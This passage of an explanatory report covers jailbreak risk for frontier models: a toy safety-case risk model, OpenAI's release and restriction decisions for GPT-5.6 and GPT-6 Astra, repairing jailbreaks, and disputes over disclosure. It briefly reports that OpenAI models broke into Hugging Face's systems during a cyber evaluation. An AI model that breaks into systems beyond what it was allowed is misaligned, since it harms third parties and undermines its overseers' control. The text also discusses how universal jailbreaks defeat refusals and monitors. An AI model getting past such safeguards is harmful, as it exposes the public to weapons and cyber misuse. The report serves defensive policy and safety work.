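where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

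Safeguards affect the result by delaying the attacker:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number an attacker would make each day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards for those requests. An attacker using the protected model (p_post) eventually reaches the same chance of success as one using the unprotected model (p_pre), but has to work longer.

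In an invented example, five people a year try to cause a disaster. Half spend 30 days on it, 30 per cent spend 90, and the rest spend 180. Without safeguards, each would make five useful requests a day. One set of safeguards adds a fifth of a day to every request, so the project takes twice as long. In the last column, attackers can instead find a universal jailbreak in ten days, after which every request works. The last four columns show the chance of success, except in the bottom row.

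| Time spent | Share of attackers | No AI model | No safeguards | Safeguards double the time | Universal jailbreak after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 180 days | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 4.7% |
| Successful attacks per century | | 0.65 | 8.5 | 2.75 | 7.5 |

The unprotected model adds 7.85 successful attacks per century, and safeguards that double the time cut this to 2.1. If attackers can find a universal jailbreak in ten days, the figure is 6.85, because ten days is a short delay for somebody who will spend six months on a project. Even so, ten days is much longer than the searches of six or seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute has reported. If the developer's limit were three extra attacks per century, it could release the model with the first kind of protection but not with the second.

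The developer Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps testing after release, with red-teamers searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If they find that risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, but risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to exploit the jailbreak. Responding within a month was fast enough in that case, but would be much too slow if an attacker could cause the harm within days.

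The written safety case breaks the conclusion into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time. The developer has to show, for example, that the model adds serious risk only through the route the experts studied, that the tests don't understate that risk, and that the developer will react within a month. This is clearly better than just stating that the safeguards are sufficient, because a critic can identify the claim that fails.

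Several important claims, including how many people will try, rest only on expert judgement. If 50 people a year tried instead of the five in the example, every figure in the bottom row would be ten times higher, and no red-team test would reveal the mistake. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't encourage more attempts. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that the method works badly for harms that need only a few requests. A developer can make every assumption pessimistic, but may then raise false alarms and hold back models that are safe enough.

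### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI published its case for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some, and says it wants finding them to take attackers considerable time and effort.

The case for release depends largely on what the model cannot do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical. In internal tests, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. It found promising ones but never turned them into a complete attack on its own. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave it 197 challenges to find and exploit new flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. Even with a perfect jailbreak, an attacker would therefore have a model that struggles against strong defences.

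OpenAI's threat model focuses on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Criminal groups and medium-sized states currently lack some of the skills, staff or money needed for such attacks, and OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 does not necessarily supply what they lack. It also believes the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. If so, broad access would let defenders fix their systems before attackers have stronger models, although OpenAI warns that this opportunity may narrow.

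The company had also strengthened the safeguards, which blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on previous models. OpenAI says it fixed everything that four private testing companies reported and also worked to block the institute's jailbreaks.

These reasons are fairly convincing for the three disasters, but less so for ordinary crime. The institute ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. It concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it has access and somebody tells it to. The institute notes that real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation. Still, Sol's difficulties with hardened software do little to protect a business with poor security, which depends much more on the safeguards, and the institute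 expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's public argument lacks two numbers that a full safety case would include: how long an attacker would need after the final repairs, and how much risk the company is willing to accept. OpenAI keeps its internal safeguards report confidential because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold techniques and weak points, but a weaker reason to withhold a time estimate. Knowing that a skilled team would need, say, 200 hours would tell attackers very little about how to proceed.

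### Why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI could not make the same argument about limited ability for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. The previous month, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, to tighten its controls.

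On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to take full control of the system.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue. The standard version refuses even to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI judged that these limits and its other safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

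The main objection is that the limits also hold back defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems while AI-assisted attacks are increasing. OpenAI replies that there is more friction at first than it ultimately intends and that access will expand. Whether this was the right choice depends on how quickly the vetting programme grows. A hospital security team that waits six months for approval can't use Astra's strongest functions in that time, while attackers can keep using other tools.

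Restricting a function also doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI's published test scores for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access rather than the default configuration, which suggests that users with that access and the public share the same underlying model. If so, a universal jailbreak of the public version might unlock at least some of the restricted abilities, and the strength of the restriction depends on the refusals and monitors that enforce it.

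A developer can avoid this weakness by not releasing the model to the public. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, only to selected, vetted customers. The company says the model helped its researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. An outsider who wanted to jailbreak GPT-6 Cyber would first have to get into a customer's account. OpenAI has gone further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it is holding back while it works to meet its safety standards.

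### How to repair a jailbreak

Repair after a release begins when a report reaches someone who can act on it. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Unlike a usual bounty, the programme pays nothing.

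OpenAI also has a round-the-clock response programme and has paid for some reports. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) describes OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, launched in April. The bounty offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get all five questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

Staff then have to reproduce the jailbreak on the same version of the product with the same settings. They need to try it several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. A jailbreak that works 20 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and staff would need 14 attempts to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work. They should also check which model answered, since a blocked request may have gone to a weaker model.

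The severity rating determines how fast the developer has to respond. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These can be crude, because a temporary block that annoys many users may be better than leaving the jailbreak usable for another week. For a minor jailbreak, waiting for a precise repair usually makes more sense.

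A lasting repair often involves retraining a classifier, but one report contains too few examples to train on. A classifier trained on it might recognise only that report's exact wording. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took a few examples of a jailbreak technique, had a model generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the enlarged set. The extra examples help a classifier learn the technique itself. Clymer and colleagues build the same idea into their safety case, in which the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

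Before installing the new classifier everywhere, the developer should test it on harmless requests. If it causes no new blocks on about 30,000 of them, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it adds fewer than one false positive per 10,000 requests. The sample should include many requests that resemble the blocked behaviour. Anthropic's repair of the Amazon bypass mostly affected routine coding and debugging, and a sample of recipes and holiday plans would not have revealed that effect.

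A temporary block also needs an end date. Suppose it wrongly stops one in every 1,000 harmless requests on a service that handles ten million of them a day. It would stop 30,000 in three days, and about 1.8 million if nobody replaced it for six months.

Outsiders should then attack the repaired system, because the people who designed a repair tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. Anthropic has promised to share future repairs for significant jailbreaks with the US government for testing, as it did after the Amazon report. Someone should first check that the testers' copy works properly, because a misconfigured copy prevented testers from verifying the final repairs to GPT-5.5.

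The retest should include attacks that played no part in the retraining. In the fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers. In those tests, the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because even a model that fails 1 per cent of the time is likely to fail at least once over many attempts.

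Finally, the developer watches for variants. It can search stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique, which may show that attackers found it before the person who reported it did. It should also keep the attack in a permanent collection and replay it after every significant update, as OpenAI did for Astra. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI committed to running its automated search for new jailbreaks continuously after launch. If a slightly altered version of the attack works, the developer should reopen the original case, because the first repair was too narrow.

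### The dispute over disclosure

None of this helps if the developer never receives the report. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in AI Frontiers that the reporting system was broken. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

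Users of Google's products can give an answer a thumbs-down but have nowhere to explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had drawn out detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Even the companies with programmes impose terms that put researchers off. To report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign an NDA. The developer then grades the work against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. A researcher whose technique also works on a competitor's model may not be free to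 warn that competitor. People who test without joining a programme may be breaking the developer's usage policies, and the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply to them.

There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer has repaired it. Anyone can copy a published prompt in seconds, and AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A jailbreak may also need to stay secret longer than a software flaw, because close variants can still work after the first repair. Google gives a related reason for not running a disclosure programme, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might block a known technique quickly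 but still need years to address the underlying weakness.

The argument for publishing is that a developer can underrate a jailbreak's severity or delay the repair if nobody else knows about it, and customers and governments can't object. The developer may even have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Secrecy can also help jailbreaks reach people more likely to misuse them. Some researchers who reject the NDAs publish on X instead, and Anthropic has written that without well-paid reporting channels, people may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

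Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

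Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. It would grade reports, alert every affected company at once, pay researchers and publish figures such as how long each developer takes to make repairs. The model for it is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC.

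The proposal addresses most of the reasons for secrecy, because an attacker gains far more from a working prompt than from learning that a company took nine days to fix a universal jailbreak. Some risk would remain, because a general description can still help a skilled person find a working prompt. A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks for every major model would also be an obvious target for thieves, so it would need very good security and a reason to keep each prompt.

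Anthropic's two sets of rules show how much of this is already possible. Researchers who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 can publish their findings and warn other companies. Those who report weapons jailbreaks need permission to do either. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to government pressure after the suspension of Fable 5 rather than to the severity of the risk. Severity may explain part of it, since nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they are public, whereas a company can still patch a software flaw. That would justify keeping the instructions secret permanently, but it wouldn't justify stopping a researcher from warning another developer whose model gives the same answers.
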